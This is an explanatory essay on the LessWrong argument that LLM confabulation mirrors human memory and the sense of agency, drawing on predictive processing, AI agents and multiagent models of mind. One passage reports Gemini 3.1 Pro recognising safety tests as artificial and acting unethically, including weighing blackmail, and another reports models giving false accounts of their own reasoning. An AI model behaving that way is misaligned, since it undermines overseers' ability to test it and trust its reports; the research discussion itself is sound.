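# Kaj Sotala's argument that language models may capture key components of human agency

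## What did Sotala argue in 2022?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. Kaj Sotala's short essay "LLMs may capture key components of human agency" appeared on 17 November 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing rationality and AI. Sotala argues that when an LLM makes things up, it is doing an exaggerated version of something people do when they remember their past or explain their own actions.

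The LessWrong user catubc made this argument, which is mistakenly attributed to Kaj Sotala. LessWrong's *Confabulation* topic page and its archive for November 2022 both list the essay under catubc's username.

Sotala wrote about minds as collections of interacting parts in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind* (2019). Two later posts by Sotala, *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* and *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI*, are about language models, and both are useful for testing what catubc claimed.

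### Predicting text, and what agency means

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text "She filled the kettle and made a pot of", it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.8 for "tea", 0.1 for "coffee" and very little for anything else. A program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, and it can produce a paragraph by repeating these steps.

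Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities fit text that people wrote. At each position the penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the writer made tea, which the model gave a probability of 0.8, the penalty is about 0.22. If the writer made coffee, which it gave 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. The training program adds up these penalties over billions of positions and changes the network to reduce the total. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true or whether it achieves anything in the world. A model that lacks some fact, such as the birthplace of a minor poet, still has to assign probabilities to the next token, and it can expect the lowest penalty from favoring plausible towns, so the method naturally produces fluent falsehoods.

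Agency here means the capacity to act towards goals, including forming plans and carrying them out. Psychologists also study the *sense* of agency, the feeling that one is the author of one's actions. A person can have one without the other. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a later essay on AI safety by Catubc, argues that dealing with a very capable AI could reduce a person's real power to affect the world while leaving their feeling of control intact. Most of the essay is about this feeling, although its title refers to agency.

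### The dispute in 2022

In 2022, people were debating whether a system like GPT-3, trained only to predict text, could plan or pursue a goal. It often seemed unable to do either. When told to write a poem, it might continue as though the instruction were a line from a longer document. There was also a more principled doubt, because it was far from obvious that predicting text would teach a network to search, which means generating possibilities, testing them and discarding most of them. If someone trained a model on medical textbooks and asked it for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most likely continuation would resemble what people had already written about curing the disease, whereas finding a real cure requires search.

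A slightly later rejoinder argues that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to make it. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which is much harder. Predicting text can therefore require more ability than the people who wrote it had, though this doesn't guarantee that a given network will come close to the best possible predictions.

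The simulator view, which dates from September 2022, complicated this argument. It holds that a language model is a general predictor that can produce many characters, some of them goal-directed. Its proponents usually compare the model to the laws of physics, which have no goals even though they govern the movements of animals that do. Similarly, a model can continue a story about a schemer, a story about a fool, or a weather report with nobody in it, and any goals belong to the characters. Users also found that a model that answered a question badly might answer it well if the prompt said that a brilliant AI was about to reply. On this view, the bad answer had been a reasonable continuation of a text in which someone answers badly.

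Some readers objected that the term "simulator" implies too much, because a network could arrive at the right next word without following anything like a human writer's process. Defenders replied that they were describing only the text, where each new token changes the state of the document and the model supplies the rule for that change. This much more modest claim leaves open what happens inside the network.

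*Language Models as Agent Models* (Jacob Andreas, 2022), a survey that appeared in December, after catubc's essay, argues that language models infer and use internal representations of communicative intentions, beliefs and goals. Prediction would encourage this because people write in order to inform, sell, console or mislead, and a reader who has worked out which of these is going on can guess the next sentence better. For the model to use such a representation, it has to affect what the model writes next. The survey also shows the limits of the models of the day, with an early sample in which a GPT-3 model falls into a loop about never having eaten grilled cheese before its mother died. It concludes that such models can be building blocks for systems that act intentionally, which is a weaker claim than calling them agents.

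### What catubc argued

Catubc approached the question from the human side. The essay is mainly about whether human agency is as solid as people suppose, and hardly addresses whether language models can do what human agents do. It suggests that part of human agency consists of something GPT-3 already did.

The link is confabulation, which means producing false memories or false explanations with no intent to deceive. Critics of GPT-3 treated its confabulations as a defect. Catubc proposed treating them as a clue, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

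1. Language models fill gaps in what they know with text that is coherent and may be false.
2. Human memory also fills gaps, in healthy people as well as in patients.
3. The human sense of agency rests on an after-the-fact judgement that needs a consistent story and does not need the true cause.
4. So the confabulation of language models may be an exaggerated form of a normal human function.

Catubc bases the claim about memory on the work of the psychologist Morris Moscovitch, who described confabulation as "honest lying". Moscovitch distinguished losing memories from distorting them. Damage to the structures that store memories produces amnesia, whereas distortion arises because remembering is partly reconstruction, as anyone can check by trying to recall yesterday's events in order. Catubc adds that normal adults, when asked about their lives, often claimed experiences they could not have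 had. Catubc also gives two examples of "motivated" confabulation: high-school students confabulated more about a romantic partner the more they had invested in the relationship, and college students confabulated more under pressure to perform. Both examples are weak evidence because Catubc gives no reference for them.

Sotala begins his argument about agency with a large speculation, that people may lack free will and cope by confabulating. He supports it with two psychological theories.

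In the comparator model, the brain keeps a copy of each motor command it sends to the muscles and uses the copy to predict the resulting sensations. If the sensations match the prediction, the person feels that they performed the action. The match can be accidental. Catubc cites work by Atsushi Sato and Asako Yasuda in which people felt agency over outside events that happened to fit their predictions, and an experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues in which people who watched someone else's limbs carry out instructed movements felt some control over them.

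Wegner and Thalia Wheatley's theory of apparent mental causation puts the judgement at the level of conscious thought. People feel that a thought of theirs caused an event if the thought fits the event, the timing is right and they see no other cause. Catubc describes the timing condition as the action coming before the outcome, but in the original theory the thought has to come shortly before the action. Catubc also takes the theory to mean that conscious thoughts never cause anything, but it requires only that the feeling of having willed something is an inference, which can sometimes be right.

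From this, catubc concludes that both theories describe a story put together afterwards, one at the level of neurons and the other at the level of thoughts, and that each story only needs to be internally consistent. The essay mentions in a note that another model combines the factors from both theories.

catubc was not very sure of the argument. The title has "may", the summary has "may be", and the main steps begin with "maybe". The essay contains no probability, no experiment on a language model and no sample of GPT-3's output. It got 27 points on the forum and no comments, so there are no contemporary objections or replies to report.

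The essay makes a correspondingly narrow claim about LLMs, that they may capture how people fill gaps in memory and form a coherent account of their own part in events. It doesn't cover choosing goals, making plans, acting on them or noticing that a plan has failed, which make up most of agency by the definition above.

### Does the inference hold?

Three claims are easy to confuse here. The behaviour claim is that language models produce the same sort of output as people. The mechanism claim is that they produce it in a similar way. The sufficiency claim is that producing output in this way is enough for agency.

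Catubc's description of a model's confabulation as an exaggerated mode of a human function depends on both the behaviour claim and the mechanism claim. It implies that the same function operates in both humans and models, which similar behaviour alone would not justify. It does not depend on the sufficiency claim, because a component of agency can be present without agency. But anyone who reads the essay as showing that text prediction produces plans and goals assumes the sufficiency claim without an argument for it.

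The claim about behaviour is reasonably well supported. People and models both tell coherent stories that turn out to be false, including about themselves. The claim that similar mechanisms produce this behaviour is harder to support. Similar outputs are usually some evidence of similar causes, but that inference is unusually weak for language models because they are trained to fit human output. Their output would look human under many different internal mechanisms.

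In 2022, an engineer came to believe that LaMDA, a Google chatbot, was conscious. Sotala recalls the novelist Peter Watts's observation that LaMDA claimed to meditate, although it had no equivalent of the brain structures people use for meditating. The model had learned from human writing, which includes writing about meditation.

Arithmetic gives a cleaner example because researchers could look at the mechanism directly. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked Claude Haiku how it had added two numbers, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. Sotala reports that its internal computation was quite different. This result partly supports catubc's argument, since the model gave a plausible but false account of its own behaviour, as the essay would lead one to expect. It also weakens the argument, because the model's explanation sounded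 human but did not describe how the computation worked.

Better evidence for a shared mechanism comes from an experiment done after 2022. Anthropic researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 what word came to mind on reading that a painting hung crookedly on a wall. They then altered the record so that the model appeared to have answered "bread", and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally replied that it was an accident. But when the researchers also inserted the internal activity corresponding to "bread" just before the model reread its supposed answer, it sometimes replied that the answer was intentional. When pressed for a connection between bread and crooked paintings, it invented a nonsensical one and then backed away from it.

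This closely resembles apparent mental causation, in which a subject claims an action as their own when a fitting thought is planted before it. Sotala draws a parallel with people, who may correctly report that they wanted something but make up the reason. The parallel is stronger than anything in catubc's essay because the researchers changed an internal state and saw the self-report change with it, which reading transcripts could not have shown. However, the effect did not appear every time, and it does not show whether the model feels anything.

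It also comes from the wrong kind of model for catubc's purposes. Anthropic had trained its Claude models to notice when words attributed to them were out of character and to move away from those words. Sotala suggests that such training makes it useful for a model to consult its own earlier states, which is of little use to a pure text predictor. If so, much of the resemblance to the human sense of agency comes from what developers added after training on text prediction, and the inference from GPT-3 was weaker than the later result makes it look.

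Another possible argument for the mechanism claim is that brains and LLMs learn in similar ways. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that brains also learn by predicting, with incoming sense data in place of tokens, and that the analogy with LLM training is very close though not exact. Even if that is right, systems that learn in similar ways can still solve problems differently, as two students can after learning by the same drill.

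Catubc's treatment of the comparator model also has a problem. The model does not require a person to know the real cause of an event, but it does require a signal from the world to compare with the prediction, and the feeling of agency weakens when the two disagree. A storyteller without this check does not closely resemble the system, and GPT-3 received only its own words as it wrote, with no signal from the world.

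The difference matters far more for planning than for memory, because a plan has to work, while a false story about why someone left a party can stay consistent forever. Sotala gave several models from early 2025 a sliding-tile puzzle and asked for the smallest number of moves. GPT-4.5 shuffled the pieces into place and gave 30 as the minimum, describing its solution as carefully reasoned and optimised. An ordinary solver found a solution in 15. Claude 3.7's written reasoning described repeated checks of its answer, while pieces vanished from its board and came back. These are confabulations in catubc's sense, coherent accounts of reasoning that had not taken place, and they did not help solve the puzzle.

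Those failures were specific to the models of the time, and Sotala acknowledged that the labs might fix them after reading about them. Even then, Claude sometimes succeeded. When Sotala first asked it in general terms how to solve such a puzzle, it named a suitable algorithm. Given the actual tiles, it then wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move answer. It succeeded because the program checked moves against the puzzle's rules and kept the ones that worked. The sufficiency claim requires a step like that, but Catubc's account of human agency has no place for it.

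## How could predicting turn into acting?

The program that solved Sotala's sliding puzzle worked because its moves could be checked against the puzzle's rules and found wrong. That kind of correction is also central to a theory from neuroscience, which holds that the brain is a prediction machine and moves the body in much the same way as it perceives the world. If the theory is right, a text predictor may be closer to an agent than it looks, and catubc's suggestion might apply to people's actions as well as to the stories they tell about them.

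### Removing an error

Predictive processing holds that much of the signaling in perception runs from the brain toward the senses. In older accounts, signals flow inward, and successive layers of the brain turn input from the eye into more and more abstract descriptions. In predictive processing, the brain constantly runs a model of the world, predicts what its senses will register next, and passes inward only the prediction error, the difference between what it predicted and what it observed. It then revises the model to make the error smaller.

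Active inference adds that a creature can also remove the error by changing the world. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on AI alignment, illustrated this with the example of a cup of tea in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). Suppose someone predicts that they will be holding a cup in a few seconds, but their hand is empty. They could give up the prediction or make it true by picking up the cup. To get from the prediction to the movement, the brain infers what the muscles are most likely to be doing now if the hand is going to be holding a cup. Higher layers settle the rough movement, and lower layers fill in the detail.

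A simple error function shows the choice between belief and action:

F = ½π_s(o − μ)² + ½π_p(μ − η)²

Here *o* is what the senses register, μ is the brain's current estimate, and η is its prior prediction. The precisions π_s and π_p set how much weight the sensory evidence and the prior prediction get. F is large when the estimate conflicts with the sensory evidence, the prior prediction, or both.

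Suppose a hand rests on a table at *o* = 0 and the prior prediction puts it at η = 10, with π_s = 1 and π_p = 4 (this example comes from neither catubc nor Sotala). If the hand can't move, the brain can only adjust μ, and F is lowest when μ is the weighted average, (1 × 0 + 4 × 10)/5 = 8. That gives F = ½(8²) + ½ × 4 × (2²) = 40, because the estimate matches neither the hand's position nor the prediction. If the hand moves to 10, the estimate can also be 10, and F = 0.

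The hand can approach 10 in steps. Moving it to 8, the current estimate, cuts F from 40 to 8. The best estimate then rises to 9.6, which cuts F to 1.6 and gives the hand a new target. Repeating these two steps brings the hand arbitrarily close to 10.

The training loss of an LLM, which adds up the penalties described earlier, is

L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_<t)

where x_t is the token at position *t*, x_<t is all the text before it, *p* is the probability the model gives to that token, and Σ adds up the results over every position. The formulas are more alike than they look. For a bell-shaped probability distribution with a fixed precision, −log *p* is half the precision times the squared error, plus a constant. So F is also a sum of negative log probabilities.

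In F, the hand can move, but in L, x_t comes from text that somebody has already written, so the training program can lower the loss only by changing the model.

According to Kulveit, most neuroscientists now accept that the brain predicts its sensory input, but whether the same machinery guides action is still disputed. Filan questioned the claim about action, asking why a brain that only needs to fulfill its prediction of a hand holding a cup doesn't look at a picture of one. Kulveit replied that a still picture wouldn't fit the rest of the brain's model of the world, but that a better fake does work. In the rubber hand experiments, researchers hide a person's real hand, place a rubber one in view and touch both at the same moments. People begin to treat the rubber hand as their own, and react when someone attacks it with a knife. These experiments are good evidence that the brain infers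 where its body is, but much weaker evidence that prediction errors drive the muscles.

### Where the goals come from

In the hand example, the system can bring F to zero more easily by leaving the hand where it is and changing η to 0. A system that can always do this never needs to act. Minimising error doesn't by itself give an animal any reason to look for food, and Kulveit concedes that under the basic theory the animal would simply make its surroundings more predictable.

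The usual solution is what active inference theorists call fixed priors, predictions that the system can't revise. If a person's temperature falls, the brain can't come to expect a colder body, so the prediction error persists until the person acts to get warm. Other goals build on these. For example, someone who learns that they wear a jacket in cold weather comes to expect to be wearing one, and that expectation leads them to put one on. Kulveit guesses that evolution connected a general predictor to older circuits that already regulated the body, which would have taken far less genetic information than specifying every useful goal.

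It is debatable whether a belief that cannot change is still a belief. Junker distinguishes "optimistic" predictive processing, which reduces desires to beliefs, from "preference" predictive processing, which adds something like desires back in. The optimistic theory is simpler but requires drastic changes to the ordinary account of motivation. The preference theory explains motivation more easily, but it resembles other frameworks that distinguish beliefs from desires, such as reinforcement learning. An argument that agency can come from prediction alone therefore depends on the optimistic theory being right.

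An LLM trained only to predict text has no obvious counterpart to a fixed prior. Kulveit suggested that later training creates a rough one by fixing the model's predictions about what a helpful assistant would write. Filan doubted this because people could undo a large model's safety training for under a hundred dollars, and anything so easy to remove is unlikely to be fundamental. Kulveit agreed that the mechanisms are quite different. A person builds their whole model of the world around the fixed priors from birth, whereas developers adjust an LLM's predictions after it has done nearly all its learning.

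### The loop that was missing

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) compared LLMs with active inference systems and concluded that they fit the theory, except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. Training corresponds to perception, because the LLM takes in text and learns a model of whatever produced it. Outputs correspond to actions, because they affect the world when people publish them, carry out the plans in them or feed them to other software. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, but developers trained a new LLM only about once a year, and little of what the old one had caused found its way into the new one's training.

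This challenged the simulator view's assumption that the model does not act on the world. Kulveit and colleagues also disagreed with some active inference theorists. Giovanni Pezzulo and others had argued that living things learn their models through purposeful contact with their surroundings, and that this gives them an understanding that text cannot supply. *Predictive Minds* treats the gap as one of degree, and tighter feedback might mostly close it.

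The comparison also helps explain confabulation. Active inference theorists describe ordinary perception as a hallucination that the senses keep in check. An LLM's training text is a poor check, because it comes from no particular time or place. Kulveit and colleagues compare training on it to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to different speakers in a different year. A listener who hears that a woman drew her sword and called for the death of heretics can't tell whether this is history, a fantasy novel or someone playing a video game. Someone who learned from such conversations would have little reason to treat current affairs as more real than fiction.

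When a plain LLM generates text, its own words go back into its input in the same form as everyone else's. Kulveit and colleagues liken this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people feel that an outside force is moving them. This is another reason to doubt that the comparator model describes a plain LLM.

Filan objected that the loop is already closed, since the model produces a token and then reads it. Kulveit agreed that this is true within a single conversation, but said that what happens there doesn't update the model, so it is more like short-term memory. He also offered a guess, which he called very speculative, that a system that learns mostly without acting will later struggle to learn a deep understanding of cause and effect.

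Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways for a model's outputs to feed back into training, each forming a tighter loop than the one before. The outputs could reach a successor's training data through the internet, developers could train later versions on users' conversations, or a model could learn continuously from its own outputs and people's replies. The researchers predicted that models would then become more agent-like and start to bring the world closer to their predictions, even if nobody set out to make agents.

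A model can make its own prediction come true without having to want anything. Suppose a chatbot comes up with a memorable way to explain a formula. Students repeat it, it gets into blogs and textbooks, and the next model trains on those. Whatever computation produced the explanation now predicts the text better than it used to, so training strengthens it.

*Predictive Minds* also predicts that self-awareness will grow. A person who could see a building only through dozens of security cameras might struggle to find themselves on the screens, and the quickest way would be to wave. Filan pointed out that the person could also look for the desk with all the monitors on it, so acting is a fast way to form a self-model but perhaps not the only one. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test either prediction experimentally.

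### What agents with tools changed

The AI agents of 2025 and 2026 close much of this loop within a single task. A coding agent edits a file and runs the tests, and the surrounding software adds the results to the text that the model reads next. If a test fails, the model has to continue from a report of the failure that it did not write.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024, since updated to cover the agent products of 2025) lists the additions that turn a chatbot into an agent. Developers give it a longer memory, have it write plans and review its own work, connect it to tools, and set several copies to work together. Feedback matters because small errors accumulate. In the paper's example, an agent follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still ends up with eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step of a fifty-step job goes right 98% of the time, the whole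 job goes right only about 36% of the time. An agent that checks its results, for instance by looking in the oven, can recover from some of these failures.

Developers have partly closed the loop between a model's outputs and their results in training as well. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) then depend on how its own outputs scored, which doesn't happen when a model learns from a fixed text.

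But rewarding a model is different from reducing its prediction error. Active inference predicts that closing the loop would produce agency even if training reduced only prediction error. Today's agents are trained with both text prediction and reward, so their success doesn't show whether this claim is right. Kulveit regards the equations of the two approaches as compatible and prefers active inference partly out of taste. That preference is reasonable, but if the equations are compatible, capable agents give active inference no special support.

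One large difference still is that animals keep learning as they act, while an LLM agent usually works with fixed weights and stores whatever it finds out in its context or in a file of notes. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions. In *Kaj's shortform feed*, Sotala similarly distinguishes systems that people can train to do an immense range of tasks from systems that can learn widely while running. On this view, LLMs are general only in the first sense.

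How much this matters depends on how well notes can replace learning from experience. A programmer who has fixed fifty bugs in the same system has usually become better at finding the next one, while an agent that keeps notes on its fixes improves only its notes. For many jobs that may be enough. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, gives a reason to expect more from learning through action. It argues that in nature, the advantages of agency for learning and problem-solving were a key driver of intelligence.

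### Models that predict themselves

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay from a training programme for AI safety researchers, makes a bolder argument that describes what a trained model does without any reference to reward. It treats each output as a claim about which world is most coherent given the text so far. When software carries out these outputs, they become actions, and the model becomes a control system that acts to make its predictions come true.

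The essay then explains why such a system would come to model itself. In chess, a player who has left a piece undefended may move quickly and look relaxed to avoid alerting the opponent. To do this, the player has to model what the opponent thinks the player is thinking. Training an LLM to satisfy people similarly rewards it for working out what users expect of it. To predict the world accurately, a system whose outputs affect the world also has to predict those outputs.

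This makes it possible to define actions and goals using only beliefs. An action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system believes it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a belief that the system considers probable and that depends on its actions, such as "I will be hydrated". "The sun will rise" is not a goal because it doesn't depend on what anyone does, and "I will freeze" is not a goal because the system considers it improbable.

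The main evidence comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, who found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised a test scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. Its behaviour varied with how it interpreted the situation. When it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation, it might treat the bad act as the expected move, but when it suspected a trap, it avoided the act. In one case it noted that it was in an obvious safety test involving blackmail, and that blackmail fitted the scenario perfectly. The essay argues that a system with stable preferences would want the same outcome in every setting, whereas a predictor would complete whatever story it was in.

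The behaviour fits the theory well, but it would fit other theories too. A person who would never blackmail a colleague may happily do it in a role-playing game, because nobody gets hurt. A model with stable preferences about the real world could likewise behave badly in a scenario it believed to be fake. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need cases where the model believes the harm is real and causing it would still fit the story.

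The definition of a goal is also too broad. Someone who drives to work expects to burn petrol, and the petrol burns only because they drive. That belief is probable and depends on their action, so it counts as a goal, even though they would gladly get there without using any. Sotala acknowledges that the definition can be too narrow as well, since a child who will one day win an Olympic medal may at first think it very unlikely. He suggests that a lasting bias towards "I will win" could change the child's other beliefs, about diet and training, to fit it. This bias amounts to a fixed prior, and the essay doesn't give a full mathematical model of how one would work.

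### An objection from living things

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that any of this makes an LLM an autonomous agent. They accept that it would count as one if agency only meant drawing inferences from representations of the world. They think that standard is too loose, because it can't separate reaching for a bicycle from being blown into it by the wind. Their own test has three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
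- **Normativity:** its goals and standards arise from what it needs in order to keep going.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with its environment, and regulates them by its own standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar counts as an agent. It makes its own membrane and machinery, it needs sugar to keep from falling apart, and it does the swimming itself. When a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the patient benefits from the movement but isn't the one acting. Larger creatures can also sustain connected habits or an identity, as a philosopher does by struggling to write a good paper.

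Barandiaran and Almendros find that ChatGPT does not meet the criterion of individuality, because people and machines maintain it from outside and its own operation does nothing to keep it in existence. They find that it also lacks normativity, because developers chose its loss function and it has nothing at stake in getting an answer right. They partly concede interactional asymmetry. A bare LLM reacts to prompts, but one that writes its own plans and then follows them partly directs its own behavior, and the components added to turn LLMs into agents let it do so to a greater degree.

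So better tools mostly help with the condition on which LLMs were already strongest. The normativity condition is harder to meet, and it concerns the same gap that fixed priors are meant to fill. In the hand example, something has to hold η at 10. The need to stay alive keeps the prior for body temperature fixed, and a company keeps an assistant's priors fixed.

One might answer that evolution also gave people their basic goals from outside. Barandiaran and Almendros could reply that an organism has to keep meeting its standards or die, whereas an LLM's weights stay unchanged whether it succeeds or fails. An agent that had to earn the money to run its own server would come closer to passing.

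Others have proposed different accounts of agency. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) define an agent by how its history, adaptive repertoire and environment influence its actions and goals, which doesn't obviously require anything like metabolism. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system.

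Even if Barandiaran and Almendros are entirely right, most of their objection doesn't apply to catubc's claim. They set conditions for being an agent, while catubc claimed only that LLMs may capture a component of human agency. A dialysis machine, similarly, does part of a kidney's work without being alive. Barandiaran and Almendros also describe LLM output as "purpose-structured", meaning that it takes the shape of purposeful activity from the human writing the models learned from, and catubc could accept that description without giving up the argument.

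The objection does apply to catubc's claim that the model and the person carry out the same function. If people confabulate partly to hold together an identity that their actions depend on, as the students who had invested heavily in a relationship may have done, then the false story serves a purpose for the person telling it. An LLM can produce a similar story with no identity at risk. It would then fill gaps as people do, but without their reason for doing so. Whether that still counts as a key component depends on whether the component is defined by how it works or by its purpose.

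## How does the claim fit a mind made of many parts?

When a person tells a false story to protect an identity, one part of the mind may produce the story while another part knows it is false. Since January 2019, Sotala has written about minds made of many parts in a series of posts called *Multiagent Models of Mind*. The series is relevant to catubc's claim because it tries to identify the components of human agency, which catubc mostly left open.

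### Why "agent" is a leaky abstraction

People usually explain each other's behavior by treating each other as agents who use their beliefs to pursue their goals. Sotala calls this model a leaky abstraction, a programming term for a simplification that hides details which sometimes affect the result anyway. The model works well for a hungry person walking to the kitchen, but badly for someone who wants to finish a thesis and spends a free afternoon cleaning the oven.

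Sotala would explain the oven as a disagreement between subagents, which are subsystems with their own beliefs, aims or habitual responses. In his account, people switch to a better behaviour when the mind as a whole thinks it is probably better, they have enough slack to consider it, and no powerful subagent expects it to end badly. A subagent that expects the supervisor's comments to be unbearable can block the writing even though the rest of the mind wants the thesis done.

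One reader objected that Sotala uses "agent" so loosely that a thermostat qualifies. This is a problem for any comparison with LLMs, since it isn't very interesting that an LLM resembles a subagent if a thermostat does too.

Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) is more specific about what a subagent does. Kulveit guesses that a subprogram tracks some variable, such as hunger or social status, "predicts" a desirable value for it, and signals a prediction error when the real value falls short. On this view, beliefs and motivations are hard to separate. Someone whose model of the world strongly predicts failure may even act in ways that cause it.

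Kulveit also suspects that the textbook model of an agent with one consistent set of preferences fits the subprograms better than the whole person. People are fairly consistent when they trade shares for money, perhaps because one subsystem is mostly in charge, but the rates at which they trade money for free time or friendship vary a lot with the situation. A critic replied that this point doesn't need predictive processing, and that predictive processing itself implies that systems that minimise prediction error behave like agents. That seems right, but it is an objection to Kulveit's choice of theory more than to the idea of a mind with many parts.

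### Reasoning through a narrow channel

To explain how the parts share information, Sotala borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's book *Consciousness and the Brain*. Many subsystems work unconsciously and in parallel. When one of their products becomes conscious, it enters the workspace, and many other subsystems start working on it together. The workspace holds only one product at a time, so the subsystems compete over what goes in, which Sotala simplifies as voting.

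Sotala's *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* (2019) uses this to explain deliberate thought. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic Type 1 processing from slower Type 2 processing. Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich define Type 2 by its use of working memory for hypothetical thinking, in which a person changes a copy of an idea but not the original. For example, someone can imagine knocking an apple out of a tree without believing that it has fallen.

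Sotala adds that Type 2 processing consists largely of Type 1 steps, with working memory carrying the results from one to the next. For example, few people know 17 × 24 automatically, but many can see at once that 10 × 24 is 240. They keep the 240 and the original problem in mind, work out that 7 × 24 is 168, and add that to 240 to get 408. Working memory stores the intermediate results, and some learned rule determines which step comes next, but neither can multiply.

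Sotala goes through ten of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's examples of deliberate thought to show that arithmetic isn't a special case. Counting the letter "a" on a page, for instance, takes sustained attention, automatic recognition of each "a" and a running total in working memory. Sotala is unsure what happens when people search their memory to identify a strange sound. The exercise makes the account plausible, but it relies on introspection and doesn't test the account against a rival.

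An LLM that writes out its intermediate steps does something similar. The network does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation may not fit into one pass. If the model writes "10 × 24 = 240", later passes can read the 240 and use it. Sotala's 2019 post doesn't mention language models, but other people on LessWrong made the comparison. In the comments on Raemon's *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?* (2020), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes recommended Sotala's post and wondered, with a lot of hedging, whether six layers of a network could do something like six human thoughts in a row. A later writer compared one automatic human step to one pass of the model, and noted that models did much better when people asked them to reason in steps.

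Sotala was more struck by the differences. Replying to Raemon, Sotala divided expertise into recognising patterns and simulating what would happen, and used a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire commander sees flames climbing a laundry chute, recognises a fire that has only just started, and sends crews to spray it from above. They report that the fire has already got past them. Surprised, he goes outside to look, sees smoke at the roof and switches to evacuating the building. GPT-2 could perhaps have predicted the order to spray from above. But after training it never compared its predictions with what happened, so it could not detect its errors.

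A coding agent that reads a failed test and changes its approach now does something much closer to what the commander did. But the comparison with the workspace is still loose. The brain's workspace holds one object at a time, and the subsystems that compete for it keep working when they lose. An LLM's context can hold a whole book, and the same network reads and writes all of it.

### Small predictors inside a person

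Sotala compared people with LLMs directly in a later post in the series, on romance, misunderstanding and what its title calls "the human LLM". The post is about social stances, which are patterns that a person wants to experience or avoid and that include someone else's behavior. For example, someone who holds out a hand to start a dance expects the other person to take it, and feels off balance if they don't.

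Suppose a man knows only two patterns for relationships with women, distant friendship and close romance. A friend confides in him, which fits the romance pattern, so he makes a romantic advance to complete it. She has a third pattern, close friendship without romance, and turns him down. To him, she keeps starting a romance and then backing out. Sotala knew of a man who reacted to such a refusal by asking why the woman had spent so much time talking with him.

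Sotala supposes that the mind is full of small entities that act like LLMs. Each has learned from examples, and from reward and punishment, how a certain kind of situation goes. If it thinks at all, it thinks of its output as what comes next, not as a prediction. Part of that output goes into the global workspace.

On this account, people get stuck when the brain is so confident in a pattern that it treats a failure of the pattern as noise. The small predictor keeps producing the same behaviour, while the person gets increasingly frustrated and usually blames the other party. A person can get out of this if another small predictor has learned to recognise what mismatched expectations feel like. Sotala gives so many examples because they are meant to train this second predictor in the reader.

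The post comes closer than catubc's essay to saying that LLMs capture a component of agency. Catubc wrote about the stories people tell after they act, whereas the small predictors Sotala describes help produce the actions. But Sotala compares an LLM with one part of a person, and other parts are needed to notice that this part is failing. The evidence is also thin, since Sotala told a reader who asked for more citations that much of the model was a synthesis of personal experience.

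### Ordering a cake a week ahead

Pattern completion explains a clumsy advance more easily than it explains a plan. An essay written in January 2023 and published in 2026 tries to account for human planning by arguing that it is a collection of separate, socially learned behaviours. Its main target is an example from Byrnes, who imagines ordering a prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, to eat a week later.

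In Byrnes's account, the brain learns a model of the world mostly by prediction, and a plan is one kind of thought the model can produce. Eating a cake for the first time attaches value to the concept of that cake. Later, the thought "I'll order one now and eat it next week" is attractive because it contains that concept, so the person picks up the phone.

Sotala doubts that a brain could learn the link between ordering a cake and eating it when the cake arrives a week after the order. He thinks Byrnes picked up the habit of ordering food well in advance from other people, and perhaps also a self-image as someone who sometimes treats himself. Sotala has enjoyed plenty of cake too, but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead.

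The delay is less of a problem for Byrnes than it looks. In his account, the reward doesn't have to reinforce a decision made a week earlier, because the person already values the cake when they think of the plan. They can learn that ordering leads to delivery by being told how shops work. That concedes something to the essayist, since the knowledge comes from other people, but a person can use such knowledge in a plan that nobody taught them.

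Changing the circumstances would help to separate the two explanations. Suppose the buyer remembers they will be at their sister's house next Friday. If a craving simply set off a habit, they would place the usual order, but if they were using a world model, they would have the cake sent to their sister's address. People often make adjustments like this even when they have never seen that combination of circumstances before, which supports Byrnes's explanation for small plans. Sotala has a stronger case with school-leavers choosing a university, as many look at universities because people their age do.

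Raemon's essay has an example that fits both views. A child who meets a wild animal in the garden may back away because the situation brings to mind his mother yelling, without having to simulate the ten steps by which she would find out. To an observer, this short association looks like foresight. That doesn't show that all foresight works this way. One reader of the cake essay pointed out that planning can also reinforce itself, because someone whose short plan goes better than expected has a reason to try a longer one.

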